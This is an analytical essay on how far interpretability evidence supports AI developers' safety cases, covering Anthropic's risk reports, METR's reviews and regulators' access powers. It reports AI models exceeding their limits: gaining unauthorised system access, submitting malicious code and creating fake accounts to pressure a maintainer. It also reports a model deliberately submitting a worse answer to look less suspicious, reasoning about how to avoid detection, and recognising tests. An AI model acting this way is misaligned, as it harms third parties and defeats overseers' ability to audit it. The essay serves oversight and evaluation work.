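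Evidence from a model's internals should be more valuable in that situation. Anthropic said in April that it did not train its models against monitors that read their activations, and both exceptions it listed concerned written reasoning. But a regulator who read the February report when it came out could not have known that one of the report's sources of evidence was weaker than it looked.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, covers the whole company and includes the risks from weapons and automated research. It describes the interpretability investigation of Opus 4.6 in almost the same words as the model's own report. An assessor who received both documents should count the investigation once.

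### Mythos Preview and the "limited" white-box work

Claude Mythos Preview was a much larger step in capability than earlier releases, so Anthropic had more reason to study its internals. Yet interpretability is less prominent in the April 2026 risk update than in the February reports, and the update has no equivalent of the February section on interpretability investigations. The evidence Anthropic lists for its alignment assessment is the audit, early use inside the company, monitoring of training, experience with earlier models, and tests of covert abilities.

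In discussing its earlier models, Anthropic argues that they showed no warning signs of coherent harmful goals after release, and that its training methods therefore tend not to produce such goals. It adds that it is "further reassured by the limited amount" of white-box investigation, or study of a model's internals, that it has done on recent models.

This gives interpretability very little weight in the case for Mythos Preview, and removing the sentence about white-box work would leave the rest of the argument unchanged. The findings support a conclusion about other models, which Anthropic extends to the new one because it trained them in similar ways. Anthropic says it gives this continuity argument less weight than before because the jump in capability was so large.

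Anthropic's main argument is a process of elimination. Its assessment found that Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless steps to finish a task, but found no sign of a hidden goal. Either the model had no other dangerous tendencies, it had some and hid them, or it had some that the tests never brought out. Anthropic considered hiding unlikely because its tests suggested that the model was bad at keeping secrets and at reasoning without writing anything down. It thought data from real use inside the company made the last possibility less likely too. It concluded "with moderate confidence" that the model had no unknown dangerous tendencies.

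A post from Redwood Research points out that this conclusion depends on the assessment being one that would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. The post also argues that the assessment isn't critical yet, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever the assessment finds. That may well be right, but then the low rating comes mostly from what people believed before the tests, and neither the audit nor the interpretability work contributes much to it.

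Anthropic became less confident between February and April. In February it rated the likely lack of harmful intent as a strong reason not to worry about two kinds of sabotage, in which a model quietly underperforms on safety research or poisons the training data of later models. In April it rated the same reason moderate for both. For the danger that a model would set up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company, it lowered the rating from moderate to weak.

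The April update also contains the kind of figures that are missing for interpretability. Anthropic reports that one of its monitors, which reads what the model writes, flagged 72% of a set of invented passages of harmful reasoning and 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic. A METR tester found an attack that got past a second monitor nearly every time, and Anthropic published that result too. These figures are imperfect because the test cases are artificial, but an assessor can use them to work out how much weight to give a lack of alarms, which isn't possible with the phrase "further reassured".

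### Steering against evaluation awareness

Anthropic used steering for a more definite purpose than the rest of its interpretability work. In February, steering was one of seven measures meant to make the tests of Opus 4.6 more realistic or to stop the model from treating them as tests. Other measures included using the real instructions from Anthropic's coding product and filtering out messages that sounded unrealistic. Researchers ran most of the evaluations that mattered to the argument both with and without steering.

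By April, the list of measures was down to three: steering, data from real use inside the company, and a new set of more realistic computer tools for the automated auditor. Anthropic largely did not rely on the new tools, but concluded that the other two measures together made the risk from evaluation awareness low.

The two measures cover different situations. Evaluation awareness cannot affect data from real use, since nobody is running a test, but employees rarely put the model in extreme or hostile situations. Anthropic uses artificial tests for those, and relies on steering to check whether the model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. If steering does not work, the results of those tests have very little protection against evaluation awareness.

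When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness, Mythos Preview became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, which Anthropic treats as some evidence that the model was not hiding these behaviours during tests.

The report then acknowledges that Anthropic has no direct evidence that steering would reliably reveal this kind of hidden misalignment. Hua and colleagues' experiment with type hints offers some support for steering in general, but nobody has shown that the result applies to Anthropic's tests. Researchers also did not use steering in the most realistic tests, which used the new computer tools.

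Anthropic leaves out most of this caution in its overall conclusion, where it says that evaluation awareness does not significantly undermine the assessment, partly because steering "did not show an increase in risk-relevant behavior". The statement is accurate, but someone who read only the conclusion would not learn that the method might have been unable to show an increase. In any safety case, assessors should check that the limits a developer describes for each piece of evidence are still stated where the developer uses that evidence.

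Anthropic could narrow this gap by training a version of the model to misbehave only when it believes it is not being tested, then measuring how often steering brings out the misbehaviour. The misbehaviour would need to be more like sabotage than adding type hints is.

### The August report and the claim that carries the others

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. The blogger thezvi goes through the report's argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

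The report calls a computation inside the model misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. Anthropic suggests that such understanding might come from "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". In April, it likewise defined coherent misalignment in terms of a hypothetical observer with perfect interpretability. Defining misalignment by what happens inside the model is sensible, since a model can scheme without its output showing it. But Anthropic still estimates the risk mainly from what the model writes and does.

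The report divides the risk it analyses into three parts:

*R* = *R*(known) + *R*(unknown, pervasive) + *R*(unknown, context-dependent)

Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to believe its models have, such as recklessness in finishing tasks. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Each part is the product of three quantities:

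*R* = (probability that it occurs) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent)

Anthropic gives no numbers for these quantities, but for each part it makes a claim about the size of the risk and the safeguards against it.

| Kind of misalignment | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Catastrophic harm is likely to be prevented |
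| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Catastrophic harm is somewhat likely to be prevented |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Catastrophic harm is likely to be prevented |

Two further claims cover what this breakdown leaves out. The first is that Anthropic's list of eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe is good enough, and the second is that the risk of somebody deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

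Most of these claims depend on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic uses this term for abilities that would let a model undermine oversight on purpose, such as reasoning without writing its thoughts down, keeping secrets out of the reasoning it does write, disguising its actions and choosing the right moments to act. Anthropic's evidence is that its models do badly at all of these in tests. It acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

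Much of Anthropic's report relies on the absence of warning signs. Anthropic has seen no signs of pervasive misalignment and concludes that there probably is none, which follows only if the signs would have been visible. Suppose, as an invented example, that an assessor starts with a 5% chance that a model has a pervasive harmful goal. Suppose also that Anthropic's assessment would miss the goal 5% of the time if the model's covert abilities were weak and 90% of the time if they were strong. After an assessment that finds nothing, the chance of a harmful goal is about 0.3% if Claim 1 is true and the model's covert abilities are weak, but 4.5% if Claim 1 is false and they are strong.

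An assessor who is 80% confident in Claim 1 should use an average miss rate of

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22%,

which leaves a chance of about 1.1%. More than four-fifths of that remaining risk comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is wrong. More behavioural tests of the same kind would do little to reduce it, since a covert model would pass those as well.

In this example, interpretability would be most valuable for models with strong covert abilities. A method that caught half the harmful goals the assessment missed in such models would lower the overall chance from 1.1% to about 0.7%. To claim that improvement, a developer would have to measure the method's miss rate on models that are good at hiding their goals, which is much harder than measuring it on models that disclose them when asked.

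thezvi thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert abilities might also recognise the tests and hide those abilities. Evidence from Anthropic's activation-to-text method gives thezvi "some reassurance" about this. That seems about the right weight, since nobody can check the method's readings against the model's actual beliefs.

Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating out of caution after recent cybersecurity incidents. On 30 July it had disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside company's misconfigured test environment gave the models access to the internet.

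These incidents weaken the argument from silence because, even if Claim 1 is true, a lack of reported warning signs is good evidence only when somebody is checking for them. thezvi notes that the models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that Anthropic found out only through a large review prompted by the events at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that the models were hiding what they did; Anthropic had the records but had not looked at them closely enough.

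The change also shows how little the ratings have depended on interpretability. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in 2025 with almost no evidence from model internals. It raised the rating in 2026, when it had much better tools, because its models had become more capable and had done things it did not expect. One of its goals, however, is to make interpretability a meaningful part of its regular alignment assessments before AI can largely automate AI research.

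### Explaining an incident after the fact

Anthropic has had more success using model internals to explain behavior it had already observed. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and activation-to-text readings helped researchers find the training data that caused this. Anthropic also reports that when Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the readings showed reasoning about how to avoid detection.

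Researchers can check the explanation of the language problem without trusting the tool, by looking for the faulty examples in the data. The explanation of the cheating is harder to check. The cheating certainly happened, but the claim about concealment is about motive, so an investigator should treat it as a strong lead and look for other signs of concealment in the model's behavior.

Investigators can also test a model's motives through its behaviour. In one of the cybersecurity incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the setting was real and ran the model again. It still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. This is good evidence that the belief in a simulation, whether sincere or not, was not the only cause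 of the attacks.

In a separate incident in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute was testing the model and had deliberately given it internet access. The institute replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic published its own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, the same month and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

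Replays like these show what changes the model's behaviour, but they leave some uncertainty about what it believed at the time, which internal readings could help reduce. If the model's activations represented the maintainer as a real person just before the attack, it would be harder to explain the attack as a misunderstanding. If they did not, Anthropic might need to work on how the model recognises real situations as well as on its values.

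Explaining a known event is easier than ruling out an unknown one. Investigators know which transcript to read and roughly where in it the decision occurred, so they can examine a few hundred words closely instead of thinly sampling millions of conversations. They also have a short list of possible explanations and can design an experiment to tell them apart. To rule out a hidden goal, researchers have to account for goals they haven't thought of, in situations they may never have created.

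Scheming is also more likely from the outset when investigators are explaining an incident than when they are screening ordinary transcripts. Suppose a tool flags scheming in half the cases where it occurred and in 5% of those where it did not. If investigators begin by thinking that scheming and confusion are equally likely explanations for an incident, a flag makes scheming about 91% likely. If they run the same tool, with the same accuracy, over ordinary transcripts, of which one in 1,000 involves scheming, a flag makes scheming only about 1% likely.

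A developer's record of explaining incidents is evidence that its interpretability tools can detect real information about a model. It is weak support for a null result in a safety case, because researchers who found the cause of a fault after users reported it have not shown that they would have found the fault without the report.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two leading developers give evidence from model internals a smaller role in their published arguments. Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming depends on its models being unable to scheme, so it resembles Anthropic's Claim 1 and will no longer hold once the models gain that ability.

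OpenAI's overview of its safeguards emphasises behaviour. Its report on the Hugging Face break-in does not discuss interpretability, although investigators had good reason to ask what the agents were trying to do.

Assessors should be careful about comparing developers by the interpretability work they publish. A company that publishes a hedged paragraph about this work opens itself to criticism it could have avoided by leaving the subject out. For example, the gaps in Anthropic's reports are obvious largely because Anthropic describes them.

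### Would a deceptive model have produced the same report?

System cards are the documents that developers publish alongside new models, and Anthropic's risk reports quote them at length. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist has objected that a deceptive model might have led to much the same system card, in which case the card is hardly evidence that the model is honest. An assessor can test this objection against Anthropic's reports by asking how each piece of evidence would differ if the model were deceptive.

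A misaligned model might have produced the same results in the behavioural audits, at least where it could recognise a test, and the same record after release. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could decide that being caught is too risky and then do nothing noticeable for many months. It thinks this very unlikely for its earlier models because they were bad at covert behaviour, a judgement that depends on the tests of covert abilities.

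A deceptive model would have a reason to fail those tests. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on two of them, keeping a password secret and taking an action at a chosen low rate, which surprised Anthropic. Anthropic thought the model was unlikely to have failed deliberately, because the details of its mistakes had innocent explanations and its reasoning showed no plan to fail. In a different evaluation, however, Mythos Preview had several suspiciously good answers and deliberately submitted a worse one to look less suspicious. This happened in a single transcript, so it is not evidence of a general strategy. But Anthropic could see what the model was doing there, and a model that kept such thoughts out of its reasoning would have been much harder to catch.

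Claude models also graded and monitored much of the evidence, so they could in theory have covered for one another. Anthropic's staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts and did not see many important misses. They had chosen a substantial minority of these transcripts without using the models' scores. In February, though, they had read only a small handful of the SHADE-Arena transcripts that a model had graded.

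Other evidence is harder for a deceptive model to fake. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model's performance did not drop. If the model had been using its wording as a secret code, the paraphrase should have made it perform worse. The model had little reason to fake this result, since nothing about a mathematics problem suggests that the answer will affect how much freedom it gets. The test does not cover sabotage simple enough to need no written reasoning, a possibility Anthropic accepts.

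The misbehavior described in the reports is also evidence against the model being a perfect deceiver. Early versions of Mythos Preview took reckless actions and, very rarely, tried to cover them up, clumsily enough for Anthropic to notice. A model that could consistently hide a goal across thousands of conversations would probably have avoided this behavior. Mythos Preview could still have had a goal that became active only in unusual circumstances.

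Interpretability ought to help answer the objection, but in these reports it only partly does. The February investigation would probably have looked different if Opus 4.6 had a coherent harmful goal, though Anthropic did not say how likely that was. The steering results for Mythos Preview would have looked different only if steering works on this kind of deception, which nobody has shown.

Anthropic's exercises with planted faults are the closest thing to a direct test of the objection. The three models that sabotaged openly would not have received a clean report, but the model whose sabotage depended on a memory file passed the audit. The objection is therefore weakest for a model that misbehaves almost everywhere and strongest for one that misbehaves only in circumstances the auditors never create. A developer could answer it much better by running its full assessment, including the interpretability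 work, on a model trained to deceive and publishing the resulting report next to the real one.

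## What outside reviewers and regulators can check

An assessor can check an interpretability finding by reading the developer's account of it, re-analysing the data behind it, or repeating the measurement on the model. Outside reviewers of frontier AI companies have mostly read documents and asked questions. They have sometimes re-analysed data but have rarely had what they needed to repeat an interpretability measurement. Their reviews are therefore better evidence about a developer's reasoning than about its interpretability tools.

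### Reading, re-analysing and repeating

Suppose a safety case relies on a deception probe that flagged none of 20,000 transcripts. An assessor who reads only the safety case can judge whether the argument makes sense, whether the developer gives the probe's miss rate, and whether the conclusion reflects the caveats stated earlier. But if the developer dropped 2,000 transcripts because its software crashed on them, the assessor will find out only if the developer mentions it.

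To re-analyse the data, the assessor needs the transcripts, the probe's score for each one, and a record of every run, including those the developer discarded. The assessor can then identify any missing transcripts, read those with the highest scores, and see how many alarms a lower threshold would have raised. This analysis still assumes the scores are correct, and they could look normal even if a bug made the software read the wrong layer of the model.

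To repeat the measurement, an assessor needs the model's activations, which are the probe's input. The ordinary interface to a commercial model returns only text. With an openly available model such as Llama 3.3 70B, anyone can record the 8,192 numbers that represent each token at each of its 80 layers. With a closed model, the assessor needs the weights, an interface that returns activations, or an arrangement in which the developer runs the assessor's code on its own computers.

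The developer could also hand over recorded activations. For a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B, one layer's activations for 20,000 transcripts of 5,000 tokens each, stored at two bytes per number, would take about 1.6 terabytes, which fits on one large disk. All 80 layers would take about 130 terabytes. The assessor could rerun the probe on these recordings but could not try new prompts or steer the model. The assessor would also have to trust that the recordings came from the model in the safety case.

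The assessor also needs the trained tool, because a description of how to build it may not be enough. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. For one large autoencoder, only about 30% of the features appeared in both versions. An assessor who trained a new autoencoder might therefore find no feature for deception even if the developer's feature was real. It makes sense to check the result with the developer's tool first, and then with a new one to see how much the finding depends on the tool.

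Finally, the assessor needs the test data and the exact settings, such as the layer, the token positions and the threshold. AISI's researchers could reproduce a published deception probe's miss rate only after finding out how its threshold had been set. An assessor should also add new test cases, since the developer may have tuned its tool to the existing ones.

Repeating a test on a fairly small sample can reveal that a reported error rate is probably wrong. If a probe catches 90% of lies, the chance that it catches 14 or fewer of 20 new ones is about 1%. An assessor who saw it catch 14 would have good reason to doubt the 90% figure, but 20 cases are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 88%.

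A recent dispute over Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how much an outsider can learn just by reading what a developer publishes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines figures from the model's system card. An investigator with interpretability tools had reviewed each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge had scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked the awareness to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

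cheema objected that the wording left the true prevalence unclear, and that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction. That is a serious gap. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit makes it look too safe. If it treats a suspected test as a game and feels free to misbehave, the audit makes it look too dangerous.

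With the scored transcripts, an assessor could compare how often the model misbehaved above and below a score of 6. But scenarios that look like tests may differ in other ways, such as being more extreme, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of awareness. To isolate it, the assessor would need access to the model in order to change its awareness and rerun the same scenarios.

### METR's reviews of the sabotage reports

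METR, which also investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the pilot report on Claude Opus 4. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, sample data from Anthropic's alignment assessments, and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm or deny ten assumptions, including that nothing in training had made the model's written reasoning look misleadingly innocent.

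The checklist led to the review's most useful discovery. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An assessor who relied on the first answer would have repeated a mistake that Anthropic had not yet noticed.

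METR could not check everything Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether their accounts agreed, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power increased between models, which mattered to its judgement of what Opus 4 could do.

METR agreed that the sabotage risk was low, but thought Anthropic had overstated two parts of the case. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that keeping quiet about a bad goal, or recognising a test, might be simple enough to need no written reasoning, so evaluation awareness could have affected the alignment assessment more than Anthropic claimed. METR also said that the early exercises with planted faults gave little evidence about subtler or rarer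 faults. The planted behaviour was so common and easy to trigger that METR was not surprised auditors had caught it, especially those who had the training data.

The pilot report barely used interpretability, so METR had little of it to review. The report on Opus 4.6 gave METR more to review because Anthropic cited several person-weeks of work on the model's internals. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* again drew on the unredacted text and an internal review, and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

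METR rated Anthropic's claims one by one. It agreed that the alignment assessment, which included the interpretability work, had found no evidence of dangerous coherent goals. But it marked itself "Uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.

METR doubted the alignment assessment partly because of evaluation awareness. It expected models to recognise artificial scenarios and traps, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often this happened or how it changed their behaviour. Another reason was that the assessment had missed misbehaviour. While measuring what the models could do, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR also agreed less strongly with Anthropic's conclusions about three of the eight routes to catastrophe, because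 those conclusions relied on the alignment assessment.

METR's review mentions interpretability only where it restates Anthropic's claim about what the assessment found. METR agreed with the risk report's overall conclusion but did not rate the interpretability investigation separately, so a regulator should not treat that agreement as confirmation that the interpretability work was good.

METR did find errors elsewhere in the evidence by asking questions. Anthropic told METR privately that its SHADE-Arena experiments on hidden side tasks had methodological problems and had probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in the other experiments. Anthropic had also reported that none of 16 employees thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had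 first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It said its confidence rested partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This was reasonable evidence for METR to use in March, but a regulator deciding whether to allow the release would not have had it. A few weeks without a major incident is also weak evidence against a goal that a model would act on only in rare circumstances.

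METR's next review relied even more on what had happened since release. In May, METR (2026) examined the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. An assessor can reasonably reject a safety case while accepting that the system is probably safe, so a licensing process should record the two judgements separately.

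### The August report and the redactions

METR's access to the August 2026 risk report varied from one review to another. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their October review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but did neither. Reviewers with this access can test whether one claim supports another, but not whether a probe's scores are correct or whether steering removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

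METR had far more access for the reviews it published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They were examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so they did not test the interpretability evidence, but their work does show what the public gets from a review with deep access.

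METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but it thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its companion assessment, METR estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

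Anthropic let METR publish these broad conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers could not judge for themselves whether METR had interpreted it correctly.

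*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what readers of a public version can miss. Anthropic publicly described a significant speed-up from AI of less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it said the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. The two versions are consistent, but an assessor deciding whether the speed-up had reached a threshold of two would want to read the private version, which is less confident.

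The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had Claude review part of the August report and published the result. Claude criticised another redaction, the removal of the whole account of an incident that it considered among the most informative about the model's alignment, and argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract version. Claude is hardly an independent reviewer of itself, as it admitted, but anyone can judge this criticism on its merits.

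Commercial secrecy is a fair reason to keep some evidence from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator with a duty of confidentiality. To judge interpretability evidence, an assessor would mainly need the redacted details that affect the error rates, such as how many tools the developer tried, which layers it read and what it excluded.

### What turns up in the raw data

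Re-analysis can find problems that careful reading would not reveal. Anthropic first searched for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests, and found the three incidents it disclosed in July 2026. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident from that set, which took place in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

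Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated scan picked out and found no other incident as serious. The larger search is reassuring, but the fourth incident came to light because METR, an outside organisation, had asked for data, and that request was useful whether or not METR analysed anything.

Similarly, METR and Redwood Research reached some of their major findings about the Hugging Face break-in only after OpenAI supplied more complete data, according to *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). The AI agents they used to help read the material repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and sounded too confident. An assessor who uses AI to search millions of transcripts therefore needs to know the miss rates of both the search and the developer's detector.

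Two competent reviewers can also disagree about the same data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of AISI's July test in nine of 43 runs. Newer Claude models behaved better in the same scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being tested. Transcripts alone may not settle this, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Measuring that recognition inside the model is a good use for interpretability, provided that both sides can do it.

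### Whether METR is independent enough

Some critics doubt that METR could check Anthropic properly, however much data it had. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too many ties to the company, too few staff and no authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses payment from developers but accepts free use of their models for research, which would otherwise cost a great deal.

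Gyges also traces part of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. The money came indirectly, through a RAND Corporation programme, and Gyges admits to having no proof that anyone intended it for METR from the start. The objection about authority is stronger, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot send its examiners away when it dislikes their findings.

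Anthropic changed the terms in October, the month after Gyges wrote. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, and wanted outside evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it did. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

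Anthropic also gave up its veto over what METR publishes. It can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. This is an improvement. In March, Anthropic could have blocked METR's review altogether. In September, when METR (2026) summarised its tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it.

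For interpretability, though, the category covering model design could limit what a public report includes. A report on a probe might have to explain which layers the probe reads and how the model arranges its computations, and Anthropic could regard some of that as protected. METR could say that it had repeated the measurement and got the same result, but outsiders might not be able to see how it did so.

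Anthropic offered the access voluntarily, so the new terms do not establish any authority to require it. They also do not settle who should pay evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

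METR's published record is some evidence of its independence. METR said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that an employee survey proved little, and that it was uncertain about a central claim, at a time when Anthropic had more control over METR's publications than it does now. Still, METR agreed in these reviews that the risk was low. That could be because Anthropic was right each time or because METR tends to share the company's view of what counts as reassuring, and we can't determine which from the reviews alone.

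Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers have to trust their honesty but not their judgement. Other scientists could then see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to companies. Cotra also thinks that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence.

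By that standard, the November assessment fell well short, though METR was not at fault. The standard also suits interpretability, because a reader told only that "the probe found nothing" has almost nothing to judge. Access alone will not solve this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. A team that excels at measuring how well a model writes software may still need an interpretability specialist to spot a probe trained on bad labels.

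### Who has repeated an interpretability result

Outsiders have repeated interpretability results mainly on models whose weights anyone can download. The AISI study of lie detectors is the best example from a government institute. The researchers had the model, the published code and enough expertise to work out why their numbers differed from the original ones.

The test of natural language autoencoders on AuditBench's Llama models was a similar but smaller effort. Outsiders could run it because Anthropic had released its code and tools. In both cases, outsiders found a weakness that an assessor would want to know about before relying on the tool.

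These studies test a method, but a safety case depends on a particular use of it. An activation-to-text tool that works on Llama may work better or worse on Claude, and nobody outside Anthropic can find out without access to Claude's activations. There appears to be no published case of an outsider repeating, on a closed model, an interpretability measurement that a developer had cited in a risk report.

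Evaluators can get access to closed models, but mostly to text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. For its evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days with a version of the model that displayed its reasoning. It also relied on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and scores on 212 benchmarks. Raw reasoning is valuable, but it is behavioural evidence. So are the results of AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, which tested what the model did when researchers changed the scenario.

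A developer could let an assessor repeat an interpretability measurement without handing over the model's weights. The assessor could write the test, bring new transcripts and watch the developer run the probe on them. To check that the developer was running the right model, the assessor could compare the model's output with the public version's. The developer would have to provide some staff time and computing power, and accept the risk that the probe would fail.

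An assessor could make the test harder by supplying several models, some with planted faults, without telling the developer which ones have them. The developer would then have to use the same tools and procedure as in its safety case. In its March review, METR made the related recommendation that Anthropic set aside some assessment methods and never adjust its models in response to them, so that a good result would be harder to get by training for the test. An outside assessor is well placed to keep such methods secret.

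### What the law lets an assessor demand

The European Union has the broadest legal powers to obtain this evidence. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information from a provider. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate the model if that information is not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a serious risk across the Union.

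For such an evaluation, the Commission can request access through the model's ordinary interface or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 92 does not mention weights or activations, but this wording seems broad enough to cover them. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. This would address Gyges's complaint about authority, because the provider could not simply withdraw an evaluator's access. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

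The Commission can therefore carry out all three kinds of check, at least on paper. It can read a developer's account, demand the data behind it, and probably repeat the measurement. To do this well, it needs people who can train a probe and recognise a badly chosen threshold.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, signed by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that providers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, the teams evaluating a model should have adequate access to it, including its activations and gradients where appropriate. (Gradients measure how the model's output would respond to small changes in its internal numbers.) Signatories should also use independent external evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

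This is the clearest support for internal access in any of these texts, but developers could dispute when "where appropriate" applies. A developer might say that a behavioural test needs only text. An assessor would have a much better case for access if the developer had used interpretability to support a safety claim, because nobody can properly test that claim without the activations.

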